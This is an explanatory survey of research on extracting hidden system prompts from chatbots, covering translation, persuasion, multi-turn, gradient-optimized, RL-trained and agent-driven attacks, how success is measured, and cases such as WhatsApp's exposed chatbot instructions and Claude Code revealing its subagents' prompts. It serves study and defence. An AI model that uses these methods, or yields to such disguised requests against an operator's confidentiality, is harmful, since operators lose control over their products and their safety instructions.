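# System prompt extraction from deployed chatbots: how often it succeeds and how long patches hold

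## What a system prompt is and why a chatbot can reveal it

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or developer running a chatbot (the operator) places before the user's messages, normally out of the user's sight. It gives the underlying language model a role, rules of conduct and often a format for its answers. Since 2022, users have been getting chatbots to repeat these instructions by sending specially written messages, known as attack queries. Recovering all or a large part of a system prompt this way is called extraction, though many papers call it "prompt leaking". Operators have responded by adding rules against disclosure and filtering replies, but users have kept finding queries that work. Whether another fix is worth the effort after a leak depends on how often extraction succeeds and how long fixes last.

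System prompts can be mundane. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023, since revised) includes a version of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude 3 that was already public in March 2024. Its eleven sentences include the assistant's name and maker, the current date and the month of its last knowledge update, followed by instructions to answer simple questions briefly and hard ones more fully. Several sentences cover contested opinions and stereotypes, and one specifies how to format code. The last is an instruction not to mention any of this unless it bears directly on the user's question.

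### How a chatbot's input is assembled

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Starting from the prompt, it produces a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before producing the next, until it produces a special token that marks the end (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *PLeak*).

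Each time a user sends a message, the application puts its system prompt in front, passes the combined text to the model and relays the response. In a longer conversation, it also includes the earlier messages and replies, between the system prompt and the newest message. Although the chat window shows the messages separately, the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens that begins with the system prompt.

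Zhang and his co-authors write this as a function:

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

Here p is the secret system prompt, q is the user's query, LM is the language model, and f_p is the service with p built in. The user sends q and receives f_p(q) without seeing p. Hui and colleagues use an almost identical formula that explicitly joins p and q end to end.

The model LM takes the system prompt p as an input on every call, because an operator can't withhold p from the model and still have it steer the reply. The full text of the instructions is therefore present whenever the model writes an answer, and the user controls the other input. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the core logic of a traditional program and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. The comparison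 holds only partly, because an ordinary program can't print its own source code unless a programmer gave it a way to do so. A language model outputs text, and copying text from its input is a large part of its legitimate work, since users routinely ask it to quote, summarize and translate.

The formula shows that p is available to the model, but the chatbot may still not repeat it on request. The probability that the model recites p depends on both p and the user's query q. Training can make a refusal much more likely than a recital, and a filter can stop a recital before it reaches the user. Operators can also keep a password out of p by having a separate program check it, and then no attack query can extract it from p.

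Early models such as GPT-3 and the original LLaMA could not tell the operator's text from the user's because, according to Zhang and colleagues, they received both as a single undivided string. Later models use markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence as the text. When Anthropic added system prompts to Claude 2.1, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted with some surprise that the system prompt was just whatever text came before the first user marker, although Anthropic promised that the model would follow instructions in that position more closely.

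Markers did not stop extraction in laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues gave models known prompts and then tried to extract them, counting an approximate success when the recovered text contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. They extracted 86.0% of prompts from GPT-4 and 95.2% from the largest Llama-2-chat model, both of which mark the boundary. They extracted 67.9% from Alpaca-7B, a small model without such markers. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that markers make extraction easier, and all of the models date from 2023. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the wider family of such attacks to the same design, in which the model processes instructions and untrusted data in one context.

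The reason models copy their prompts so easily is less settled. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) offers two hypotheses. The first is that exposure depends on the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the model. The second is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, provides a direct path for prompt tokens to reach the output. Hui and colleagues point out that the first few tokens matter most to an attacker, because a model that has begun to reproduce a text tends to complete it. Each copied word becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes the next word of the prompt more likely to follow.

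### What operators put in system prompts, and why they hide them

The Claude 3 prompt is for a general-purpose assistant. A specialized application usually relies more on its prompt, which may be nearly all that distinguishes the application from the bare model. Yang and colleagues describe early applications in which the system prompt contained most of the task logic and the limits on behavior. Newer applications also search document collections and call outside tools, but the prompt still coordinates the work. Some prompts also include a few sample questions with good answers to show the model what the developer wants.

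Operators usually keep system prompts secret for commercial reasons. Zhang and colleagues observe that many products run on a model anyone can rent, so a person who obtains the prompt can more or less reproduce the product. Some websites even sell prompts. The other reason is security. Mozes, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* that a user who knows the system prompt can more easily get past its safety instructions. This argument is strongest for prompts that operators rely on to restrict what users can do, and much weaker for those that mostly set the tone and the date.

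Not every operator wants secrecy, and some companies publish their prompts. The best count of developers' preferences comes from Poe, a platform run by Quora where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model and choose whether to keep its system prompt confidential. Hui and colleagues found that developers had chosen confidentiality for 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%), but not for the other 3,220. The figure covers a single platform at one time, and a menu setting is weak evidence of how much a developer would mind a leak.

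### Three kinds of target

Reports of extraction often name only the model ("GPT-4 leaked its prompt"). They leave out the product, which is the most important thing about the target because quite different products can use the same model.

The most prominent targets are the large AI companies' own chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tried their methods on Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude 3. These companies write the prompt, run the surrounding software and in most cases have trained the model too, so they can change any of these after a leak. They can also change the prompt for unrelated reasons, which makes it harder to compare an extracted prompt with an older published one.

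Third-party applications are far more numerous. Their developers write a system prompt and leave the rest to a platform such as Poe, OpenAI's GPT Store or ByteDance's Coze. A developer who discovers a leak can rewrite the prompt but can't retrain the model. The platform often could, since it typically has access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. But Yang and colleagues note that one model tends to serve many products, so changing it for one could make the others worse. In their view, realistic defenses leave the weights unchanged.

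A programmer can also send text straight to a model through its application programming interface (API), without a chatbot product in between. In such a bare API call, the programmer writes the whole input, including any system prompt, so there may be no hidden text to find. The model may still produce something when asked for its instructions. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models can write plausible system prompts, about as good as those people write, so a convincing answer from a bare API call may be invented. Researchers instead supply their own prompt through the API and try to recover it. Their laboratory results are weak evidence about commercial chatbots whose operators have added filters.

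### The first reports, and the attacker they suggest

Prompt extraction is about as old as building products on prompts. In September 2022, Willison described how a developer could make a translation service by combining the user's text with a few prewritten words and sending the result to GPT-3. He said the prewritten words would become valuable property for companies built on such prompts, and gave an example of an input that made the model reveal them.

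Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named the attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They described two goals a hostile user might have when attacking an application built on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, the user tries to make the model abandon its task and do something else. In prompt leaking, the user wants the original instructions, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines the aim as making the model print part or all of them. Perez and Ribeiro stressed that either attack took little skill, since simple handwritten inputs were enough.

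Individual users then reported extracting system prompts from Bing Chat in February 2023 and later from GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. They usually had no original prompt to compare with the chatbot's reply. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for their study, which mainly used prompts whose wording they already knew.

In nearly all of this work, the attacker is an ordinary user who can send messages and read replies, through the public chat interface or an equivalent, but has no access to the model's weights, the operator's servers or the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues allow about 100 queries and reset the service between them, so that each attempt starts a fresh conversation. They also rule out access to token probabilities, which other researchers have used to reconstruct prompts. Yang and colleagues set no limit on the number of queries. Hui and colleagues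 develop their attack queries on a model of their own before sending any to the target.

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so a query that has failed once may succeed on another try. If attempts are independent and each works with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s at 2% and k at 100, that chance is about 87%. A defense that stops 98 attempts in 100 would therefore look strong in a test that sent each query once, but would fail against most people willing to spend an afternoon on it. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, because a filter that reliably catches one kind of copy will also catch it on the hundredth attempt, so attackers vary their queries. Running all 105 queries that Zhang and colleagues used cost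 less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4.

### Prompts that come out by other routes

Hidden instructions can also become public without anyone extracting them from a chatbot. People find them in web page source code or software packages, and intruders can take them from a company's systems. These finds can be very informative, but they don't count as successful extractions because no message to the chatbot produced them.

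Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that his privacy firm, Redact, read all 545 pages linked from the help center of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and found 102 blocks of text on 80 of them that never appeared on a visitor's screen. Most were harmless, but one, on the page about deleting an account, told an AI not to recommend contacting a data protection authority. Redact discovered the text on 8 October 2026. On 15 October it still saw the two notes it had singled out, and on 18 October it found that every block was gone.

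When WIRED asked WhatsApp about the notes, the company replied that they were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them in its help pages. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), the spokesman did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had picked it up. Rijo (2026) asks the same two questions in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*.

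The blocks were spread over individual help pages, which suggests that the chatbot received each one with its page rather than as part of a single standing system prompt. Either way, the episode does not show whether the support chatbot would have disclosed its instructions to a user who asked. The repair also differed, because WhatsApp could delete the text from its public pages while the chatbot kept using it. An operator who deletes a system prompt from the model's input to stop a leak also loses the instructions.

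## How extraction techniques work

An attacker who can only send messages has to get the system prompt through the model's replies. The simplest way is to ask for it. Most other techniques try to get around whatever makes asking fail, usually the model's training to refuse or an output filter (software that blocks replies containing the prompt). Nearly all the evidence on how well these techniques work comes from laboratory tests in which researchers supplied the hidden prompt themselves.

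### Direct requests

In a direct attack, the attacker asks the model to repeat the text that came before the query, often without mentioning a system prompt. Some attackers first tell the model to disregard earlier instructions. Others supply the opening words of an answer, so that the system prompt becomes the most likely continuation, or invent an exchange in which the assistant has already refused once and the user has rephrased. These attacks work because users routinely ask models to repeat text, and the request doesn't have to look hostile.

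In a controlled experiment in 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on 11 models. They wrote five queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Their hidden prompts came from three collections: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages that ChatGPT users had shared online, and 153 role descriptions resembling the prompts of real products. For each hidden prompt, they kept the reply that a separately trained model rated most likely to be genuine.

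The full set of queries cost under $1 per prompt on GPT-4, but the researchers had hundreds of prompts to test, so they sent that model only the 15 queries that had worked best in development. Those 15 produced the 86.0% approximate success rate and recovered 63.3% of prompts with every sentence exact. The approximate rate was lowest for the generated task instructions (76.2%) and highest for the role descriptions (94.1%), which look most like what operators write. The researchers could often use a recovered prompt to identify the underlying model too. They ran the prompt on six candidate models, compared the replies with the service's own, and picked the right model for 71.7% of 60 simulated services.

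These figures are now out of date, and the main experiment included no filter and no defensive instruction (a sentence telling the model not to reveal its prompt). By the end of 2024, *PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described popular models as declining direct requests for the system prompt.

Attackers disguise their requests so that the model doesn't recognize them as ones to refuse. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* compares openly worded queries with disguised ones, such as a request to repeat something several times. On a small Llama-2 chat model, the disguise raised the rate of complete extraction from 2% to 37%. The paper concludes that newer models are consistently weaker against disguised queries, but its figures for GPT-4 are mixed. With the disguise, complete extraction fell from 79% to 65% on one early version and from 35% to 24% on another, and rose only from 45% to 48%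 on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Changing the form of the output

Other queries ask for the prompt in an altered form, such as a translation, a simple cipher, the words in reverse order or a symbol between every two words. The attacker then undoes the change. A filter that looks for the prompt's own wording finds no match in the altered text. The altered form can also get past refusal training. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model can handle unusual formats and framings that its developers never trained it to refuse.

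Zhang and colleagues used translation against live products. Bing Chat had instructions to refuse to discuss its prompt, and an attack query in English failed. The same query in Japanese produced a Japanese version of the prompt, which the researchers translated back into English. They suspected that an output filter had stopped the English reply. They preferred languages that share little vocabulary with English, such as Finnish and Japanese, and compared results across several. A prompt recovered this way rarely keeps its exact wording, because it has been translated twice.

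The technique fails when the model can't carry out the transformation. Zhang and colleagues asked three models behind a filter to alter their output. Almost no prompts got past the filter with the smallest model, Alpaca-7B, but most did with Llama-2-chat-70B. Nearly all the successes used inserted symbols, because none of the three could reliably apply a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Better models can use more encodings, so a filter that matches exact wording becomes weaker when the operator upgrades the model behind it.

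### Persuasion and gradual requests

A persuasive query gives the model a reason to comply. Zheng and colleagues catalog appeals to authority, urgent deadlines, flattery, offers of an exchange and claims that other assistants already share their instructions. These queries exploit what the researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to withhold certain things, and a good enough reason can lead it to help instead of withholding.

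"Introspection", the persuasive technique that succeeded most often in their tests, is mild by comparison. It invites the model to reflect on the guidelines that shape its behavior, without asking for a secret text. Users often have good reason to ask a chatbot what it can do and how it works, so an operator who forbids all such answers makes the product worse at explaining itself. However, the attacker usually gets a description of the instructions rather than the instructions themselves.

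Gradual attacks spread the request over several messages. The attacker may start with a trivial question about the assistant and ask for a little more each time, or demand the whole prompt, accept the refusal and then ask for an outline to build on. The attacker may also say something false about the prompt so that the model corrects it, or start with unrelated tasks and end by asking the model to fill in a configuration template. In most messages the attacker asks for little, and the model's earlier answers stay in its input, which makes similar answers more likely.

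Zheng and colleagues describe a two-message attack on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. In the first message, the attacker posed as a developer who studied AI assistants and offered to help with a coding task. In the second, the attacker said that other models had shared their guidelines and asked GPT-5.2-Codex to share its own. This attack worked where a single introspective question had failed, and a more resistant case took 11 turns. The researchers did not have the real system prompts for these targets, so they counted an extraction as successful when separate attempts gave similar answers.

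Software that checks each message separately is poorly suited to stopping a gradual attack. Checking the whole conversation is more likely to work, and starting a new conversation clears the earlier answers the attacker has built up.

### Queries optimized by computer

Handwritten queries are limited to what an attacker can think of. PLeak, a method developed by Hui and colleagues, searches for a query automatically. The query it finds doesn't have to read like a sensible request, as long as its tokens make the model likely to start repeating the system prompt.

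The search needs to see inside a model, which the attacker can't do with the target. The attacker therefore uses a substitute (a "shadow" model) and a collection of system prompts whose text is known. For a query q, PLeak measures how badly the substitute recites those prompts:

L(q) = − Σ_p (1/n_p) Σ_i log Pr(p_i | p, q, p_1, …, p_{i−1})

Here p is one of the known prompts, n_p is its length in tokens and p_i is its i-th token. The inner sum adds the log probability the substitute gives each correct next token, given the prompt, the query and the part it has already recited. A lower L means a better query.

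PLeak starts with an initial query and uses gradients to estimate how L would change if one token of the query changed. It tries the most promising replacements for each position and repeats until L stops falling. At first, L covers only the opening tokens of the known prompts. PLeak then extends it in steps to their full length. This keeps the search manageable and focuses it on the opening tokens, which matter most.

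A model is likely to reproduce a long prompt exactly only if it copies each token correctly with very high probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the model copies each one correctly with probability 0.99, given that the earlier ones are right. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 0.999 per token, it is about 82%.

The attacker then sends several optimized queries to the real target and keeps the text that the replies have in common. This recovered the exact prompt for 68% of 50 live applications on Poe, compared with 20% for handwritten queries. Nie and colleagues object that gradients are impractical in many settings because they require access to a model's internals. PLeak avoids this by using a substitute model, but a query optimized on the substitute may not work on the target.

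PrivAgent, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train an open language model to write attack queries, adjusting the model toward queries that earn higher rewards. Each query goes to a target model with a known hidden prompt, and the reward measures how closely the reply resembles that prompt. The method needs no gradients from the target. Partial matches earn some reward because, if only complete extractions counted, nearly every early attempt would score zero and training would be little better than random search. PrivAgent also adjusts the randomness of the attack model's writing according to how well the model is doing, and it encourages varied queries.

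Once trained, the attack model can work on new targets without seeing their prompts. Nie and colleagues found that it outperformed earlier automated methods on six models. After they fine-tuned an open model to refuse the queries PrivAgent had produced, the model resisted even attacks retrained against it. Zheng and colleagues criticize a later version, called LeakAgent, for learning from only 87 harmless prompts and not accounting for prompts that contain defenses.

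### Inferring the prompt from ordinary replies

A system prompt influences ordinary answers, so those answers contain some information about it. A 2024 method, output2prompt, uses this information without asking for the instructions. The attacker sends the chatbot a fixed set of questions and gives the replies to a second model, which is trained to infer the prompt that probably produced them. A related method, T-GPS, repeatedly revises a draft prompt to fit a reply in which the chatbot introduces itself.

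The questions put to the chatbot can be ones that any customer might ask, so it has no obvious reason to refuse. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which a defensive instruction did not make output2prompt less accurate. The similarity between the reconstruction and the real prompt was 42.4% without the instruction and 43.2% with it.

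The instruction had little to protect, however, because output2prompt recovered on average 0.34% of structural keywords across 150 hidden prompts. Li and colleagues use that term for the words that name a prompt's role, tools, concepts and rules. The method can only use what the replies reveal. A rule about refunds leaves no trace if nobody asks about refunds, and many different prompts can lead to the same answer. The method can recover a chatbot's general purpose, but it is a poor way to get the chatbot's instructions.

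### Agents that choose among techniques

JustAsk, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, uses a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and work through many steps, to choose which extraction technique to try next. The idea came from a test on a live product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which revealed its system prompt when the researchers asked for it. Its subagents, which handle narrower tasks, refused at first, but Claude Code got them to reveal theirs after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

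JustAsk has 28 techniques, which its designers call skills. Fourteen use a single message and 14 use a sequence of messages. For each target, the agent works through a loop:

1. It calculates a score for every skill and picks the highest.
2. It writes the actual message or messages for that skill and sends them.
3. It compares the reply with other extractions and records a success (1) or a failure (0).
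4. It updates the skill's record and, after a failure, starts again, up to a limit of 20 attempts.

The score is a standard rule for problems of this kind, called the upper confidence bound:

UCB(s) = r̄_s + c√(ln N / n_s)

In this formula, r̄_s is the share of attempts with skill s that have succeeded, n_s is the number of those attempts, N is the number of attempts with all skills, and c is a constant set to √2. The first term is larger for skills that have succeeded more often, and the second is larger for skills with few attempts, since a poor record over two tries is weak evidence against a skill.

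An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts, eight using translation, with four successes, and two using a gradual request, with none. Translation scores 0.5 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 8), or about 1.26. The gradual request scores 0 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 2), or about 1.52, so the agent tries it again even though it has failed both times. If the gradual request fails a third time, its score drops to 1.26 while translation's rises to 1.27, and the agent goes back to translation.

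Zheng and colleagues say that people designed JustAsk's 28 skills and that the skills are fixed. The agent, which they call "self-evolving", learns only which skill to select. Even this learning is hard to see in the published pseudocode, which ends the run at the first success. If the records start empty for each target, every skill's success rate is still zero at each choice, so the rule picks the skill with the fewest attempts. Past success can guide the choice only if the agent keeps records from earlier runs or continues after succeeding.

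Tests with known prompts suggest that the selection rule mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. The researchers scored each extraction by its similarity in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 for a perfect match. Against Claude Sonnet 4, an agent making plain requests scored about 0.80 whether it had three, five or ten attempts. JustAsk scored 0.756 with three attempts, 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten. Choosing skills at random took ten attempts to reach 0.867. In a separate comparison on six other models, the full system beat the same agent without the skills on five and did worse on Mistral Large. Each of those results averages only three runs.

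Zheng and colleagues also compared several types of technique on one hidden prompt of 1,168 tokens, allowing three attempts each. The handwritten templates came from Raccoon, an earlier benchmark.

| Technique | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates (Raccoon) | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Optimized queries (PLeak) | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
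| Inference from replies | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| Agent choosing skills (JustAsk) | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

The handwritten templates did much better than JustAsk on two models and equally well on a third. JustAsk did better only on GPT-4o, and by a small margin. One prompt is too few to rank the methods, but the results give no reason to think that more sophisticated attacks are generally stronger.

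### Services that show only part of the output

Many newer services use agents, language models that operate software. Users may see only an agent's clicks, typed text or final answer. Agents' system prompts are also longer because they have to define tools and procedures. Li and colleagues found that an existing attack recovered less of the system prompt as prompts grew longer and more structured, and even less when the researchers hid everything except the final answer.

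The researchers' own method, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of the parts a system prompt usually has. It drafts a rough version of the whole prompt, then splits the draft into parts and works on each one separately. One model sends a query to the chatbot. A second model reads the reply, revises the draft and notes in plain language what still seems to be missing. The first model uses that note to write its next query. The researchers call these notes "text gradients" because they point toward a better draft, though they involve no calculus.

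A third model decides when to stop, using the share of new words in each draft and the similarity between successive notes. For example, if a draft adds 20 new words to an earlier 200, the gain is 10%. If the gain stays low and the notes stop changing, the method treats that part as finished. If new words keep appearing while the notes stay the same, the attacking models may be making things up, so the method restarts with a different line of questioning.

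All tests took place in the laboratory. ExtraHerO recovered an average of 30.9% of the structural keywords from GPT-4o chatbots with 150 hidden prompts, against 20.0% for the next best method. The researchers also tested six agents that operate phones, websites or computers, placing the attack query as visible text on a web page the agent would read. ExtraHerO's keyword recovery ranged from 4.0% for SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very long, to 76.9% for MobileAgent, while most rival methods recovered none.

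In a separate chatbot test, a defensive instruction cut ExtraHerO's keyword recovery from 49.9% to 14.6%, although the overall similarity score fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%. Li and colleagues note that neither their method nor the competing methods were designed to get around defenses.

The researchers also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with a later attack, in which the attacker tries to make the chatbot print a set phrase. The attack succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with ExtraHerO's reconstruction. But it also succeeded 40.7% of the time with output2prompt's reconstructions, which contained almost none of the right keywords. The researchers worded the attack differently when they included an extracted prompt, so the new wording may account for much of the gain.

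### Which prompts and models leak more

The same technique can succeed on one prompt and fail on another. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* studies why, using 961 prompts that include role descriptions, technical descriptions of software tools, and leaked instructions from OpenAI's custom chatbots.

Larger models leaked more in tests of the Pythia family, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, share the same training data and differ only in size. The pattern is much weaker across unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between extraction rates and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GPT-4 leaked slightly less than GPT-3.5.

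Longer prompts were harder to extract in full but more likely to leak in part. For prompts averaging 663 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model leaked at least 12 consecutive tokens almost every time. Longer prompts contain more 12-token sequences that could leak, which explains at least part of this effect.

The prompt's format also affected extraction. Among prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, the rate of complete extraction was close to zero for most of those in ordinary prose, but tool descriptions in JSON, a structured data format, could still be extracted in full. This is surprising because those descriptions contain web addresses and generated keys that look hard to reproduce. An operator's tool definitions may therefore leak exactly even when the surrounding prose comes out garbled.

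The evidence for the paper's familiarity hypothesis is mixed. Prompts with lower perplexity leaked more often, but changing prompts to make them less familiar didn't always reduce leaks. Inserting random tokens reduced complete extraction on Llama-2 from 37% to 14%, while rephrasing the prompts raised it to 59%. Both changes increased average perplexity, so perplexity alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the rephrased prompts were still familiar because a language model had written them.

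To test the other hypothesis, that the model copies its prompt directly through attention, the researchers compared three exact extractions with three failures. In the successes, eight to ten of the model's attention heads linked tokens in the prompt unusually strongly to their copies in the reply. The failures lacked this pattern, but six cases are too few to show how general it is.

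## How a claimed extraction is checked

When a chatbot prints what looks like its system prompt, the text may be genuine, partly genuine or invented. Without the original, an outsider can't easily tell which. The reliability of an extraction claim therefore depends on what the researchers compared the text with and how close a match they required.

### Comparing a reply with the real prompt

A claimed extraction is easiest to check when researchers have the real prompt from a source other than the chatbot's replies, but they still have to decide what counts as a match. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) uses an exact-match score that requires the reply to be identical to the prompt, so a reply that adds a short greeting before the full prompt fails. Zhang and colleagues' exact match requires only that every sentence of the prompt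 appear verbatim somewhere in the reply. A greeting doesn't affect the result, but a changed capital letter or an extra space still makes the reply fail.

Their approximate match tolerates small differences:

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here p is the sequence of tokens in the prompt, and g is the sequence in the attacker's guess. LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, even with other tokens in between. The left side is the share of the prompt that the guess contains.

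An invented 20-word prompt shows what this rule misses: "You are Pia, a travel assistant. Answer in two sentences. Never discuss refunds. Send all complaints to the help desk." For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and capitals and punctuation don't matter.

- One reply copies everything except "never" and "all". It has 18 of the 20 words in order, exactly 90%, and counts as a success even though it now tells the assistant to discuss refunds.
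- Another reads, "You are Pia, a travel assistant. Keep answers to two sentences. Do not talk about refunds. Forward complaints to the help desk." It keeps every rule, but only 14 words match (70%), so it fails.
- A third copies the prompt perfectly and adds five made-up rules. It scores 100%, because the formula ignores additions.

The choice of measure can greatly change the reported success rate. When Zhang and colleagues tried to extract role descriptions from the smallest Llama-2-chat model, they succeeded 76.5% of the time by the approximate measure and 14.4% by the exact one.

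Neither measure can recognize semantic extraction, which recovers what a prompt says in other words. For that, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors e_A and e_B point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the result is 0.9 or above.

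Embedding similarity is higher for texts on the same topic, so a reply can score well without containing the prompt's particular rules. When Zheng and colleagues compared techniques, a method that only inferred the prompt from ordinary answers scored 0.673 on Claude Sonnet 4. A score near 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot disclosed its instructions.

### Agreement between attempts

When researchers don't have the real prompt, they can check an extraction by comparing it with others from the same service. If different attack queries produce the same text, the chatbot is less likely to have made it up. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions of known prompts and used it to pick the most likely extraction. The model compares each extraction with the others from the same service and estimates how much of the real prompt that extraction contains. When the estimate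 was at least 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time on the chatbot models they highlight, except Alpaca-7B, where it was correct 80% of the time.

Those tests all involved services that had a hidden prompt, so they don't show how often the method would accept an answer from a model that had none. A model may have learned in training to describe itself in much the same way whenever asked, and its answers would then match each other without being copied from a prompt. A useful control is to send the same queries to the model when its system prompt is known to be empty. If it gives the same answers, they probably didn't come from a system prompt.

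Independent replies that share several hundred words in the same order are hard to explain as separate inventions. It is much less surprising for invented replies to make similar points, especially points that most assistants would make.

### Where the real text comes from

Laboratory researchers know the real system prompt from the start. For a live product, the most direct source is the operator. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products in an archive that, according to Willison, goes back to July 2024, and xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot.

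A published prompt can still differ from the one in use. When xAI explained why Grok had produced antisemitic replies, it partly blamed a sentence that it quoted from the system prompt. Willison found that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand.

Some coding assistants are open source, so anyone can read their instructions in the code. Willison (2026) quoted an instruction from OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Closed programs that run on a user's computer can also contain their prompts. People have unpacked the software package for Claude Code, and in March 2026 a stray file in a public software registry exposed its source code.

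The JustAsk team used that leak to check extractions it had made in January. The online gallery *System Prompt Open* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a match of 85–95%. It also lists errors. One extraction omitted two whole sections and about 40% of the prompt's detailed points on code style. Another gave reasons for formatting rules that the source did not contain. Anthropic may have added some of the missing text between January and March.

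A developer can confirm that a text is genuine, as WhatsApp did with the hidden notes in its help pages. The text may still be incomplete, and a company has little reason to point out what is missing.

### When the prompt has changed

Zhang and colleagues encountered a changing prompt when they tested Claude 3 Sonnet. Their public copy of its system prompt was dated 4 March 2024, but one of their extractions gave the date as 13 March. When they used translation queries in several languages, the replies always omitted three sentences from the public copy: one about helping with views that Claude disagrees with, one about stereotypes and one about controversial topics. The replies also contained a new sentence about being unable to open links or videos.

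A comparison with the public copy would count this as a failure. The missing sentences contain 86 of its 209 words, so even a perfect copy of the rest would cover only about 59%, below the 90% threshold. Under the exact measure, it would also fail because the prompt includes the current date.

The extracted text was the same in different languages, so the researchers think Anthropic probably changed the prompt between the two dates, in which case the extraction may have been complete. The model may instead have left out the same three sentences each time, since all three concern sensitive subjects, but this wouldn't explain the new sentence. Anthropic's archive starts too late to settle the question. Avoiding this uncertainty requires a ground truth from the same day as the extraction, which few studies of live products have.

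### The claim that all 41 models leaked

Zheng and colleagues report that JustAsk, their agent for choosing extraction techniques, succeeded on all 41 models they tried in January 2026. Twelve were available only from their makers, 23 had publicly downloadable weights, and 6 were fine-tuned versions made by others. They judged success by agreement between attempts, requiring a "consistency score" of at least 0.7. The score averages two embedding similarities, one between answers obtained with the same technique and one between answers obtained with different techniques.

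The success rate falls from 100% at a threshold of 0.7 to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The researchers say they chose 0.7 by examining the scores of successful and failed attempts. The lowest score among the 41 models was 0.715, so the perfect result depends on that choice.

Their worked example shows how easy the threshold is to reach. Two answers both describe an assistant that aims to be helpful, safe and honest and refuses illegal requests. The answers have a similarity of 0.891, but almost any commercial model could have given either one.

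The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The full results table gives both similarity scores for every model, but its caption says the researchers recorded the first for only 2 models and the second for 32. The table even lists both scores for MiniMax M2.1, although the researchers describe a single attempt on that model that needed no further validation, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

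The researchers' grading of the extracted texts is more informative. They rate only one model's text, from Grok 4.1 Fast, as verbatim (2%). They rate the texts from 12 models (29%) as "strong semantic", with detailed structure and specific rules, and those from the other 28 (68%) as "weak semantic", with a basic identity and generic guidelines. A weak result would be of little use to someone trying to copy a product, and it is the kind of text a model could most easily make up.

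### Whether there was a hidden prompt to find

Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, which its *Quickstart* describes as a single programming interface to hundreds of models. These were therefore API calls rather than conversations with finished chatbots. The paper doesn't state whether the calls carried a system prompt, which the researchers, OpenRouter or the company running the model could each have added.

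Some model companies add hidden text to API calls. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the correct answer, even when he supplied his own system prompt. A model can't learn today's date in training, so its input must have contained the date.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, reported extracting a short text with the date, some remarks about output format and a wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it answered "about 3/10", which supports at least that part of Hughes's report.

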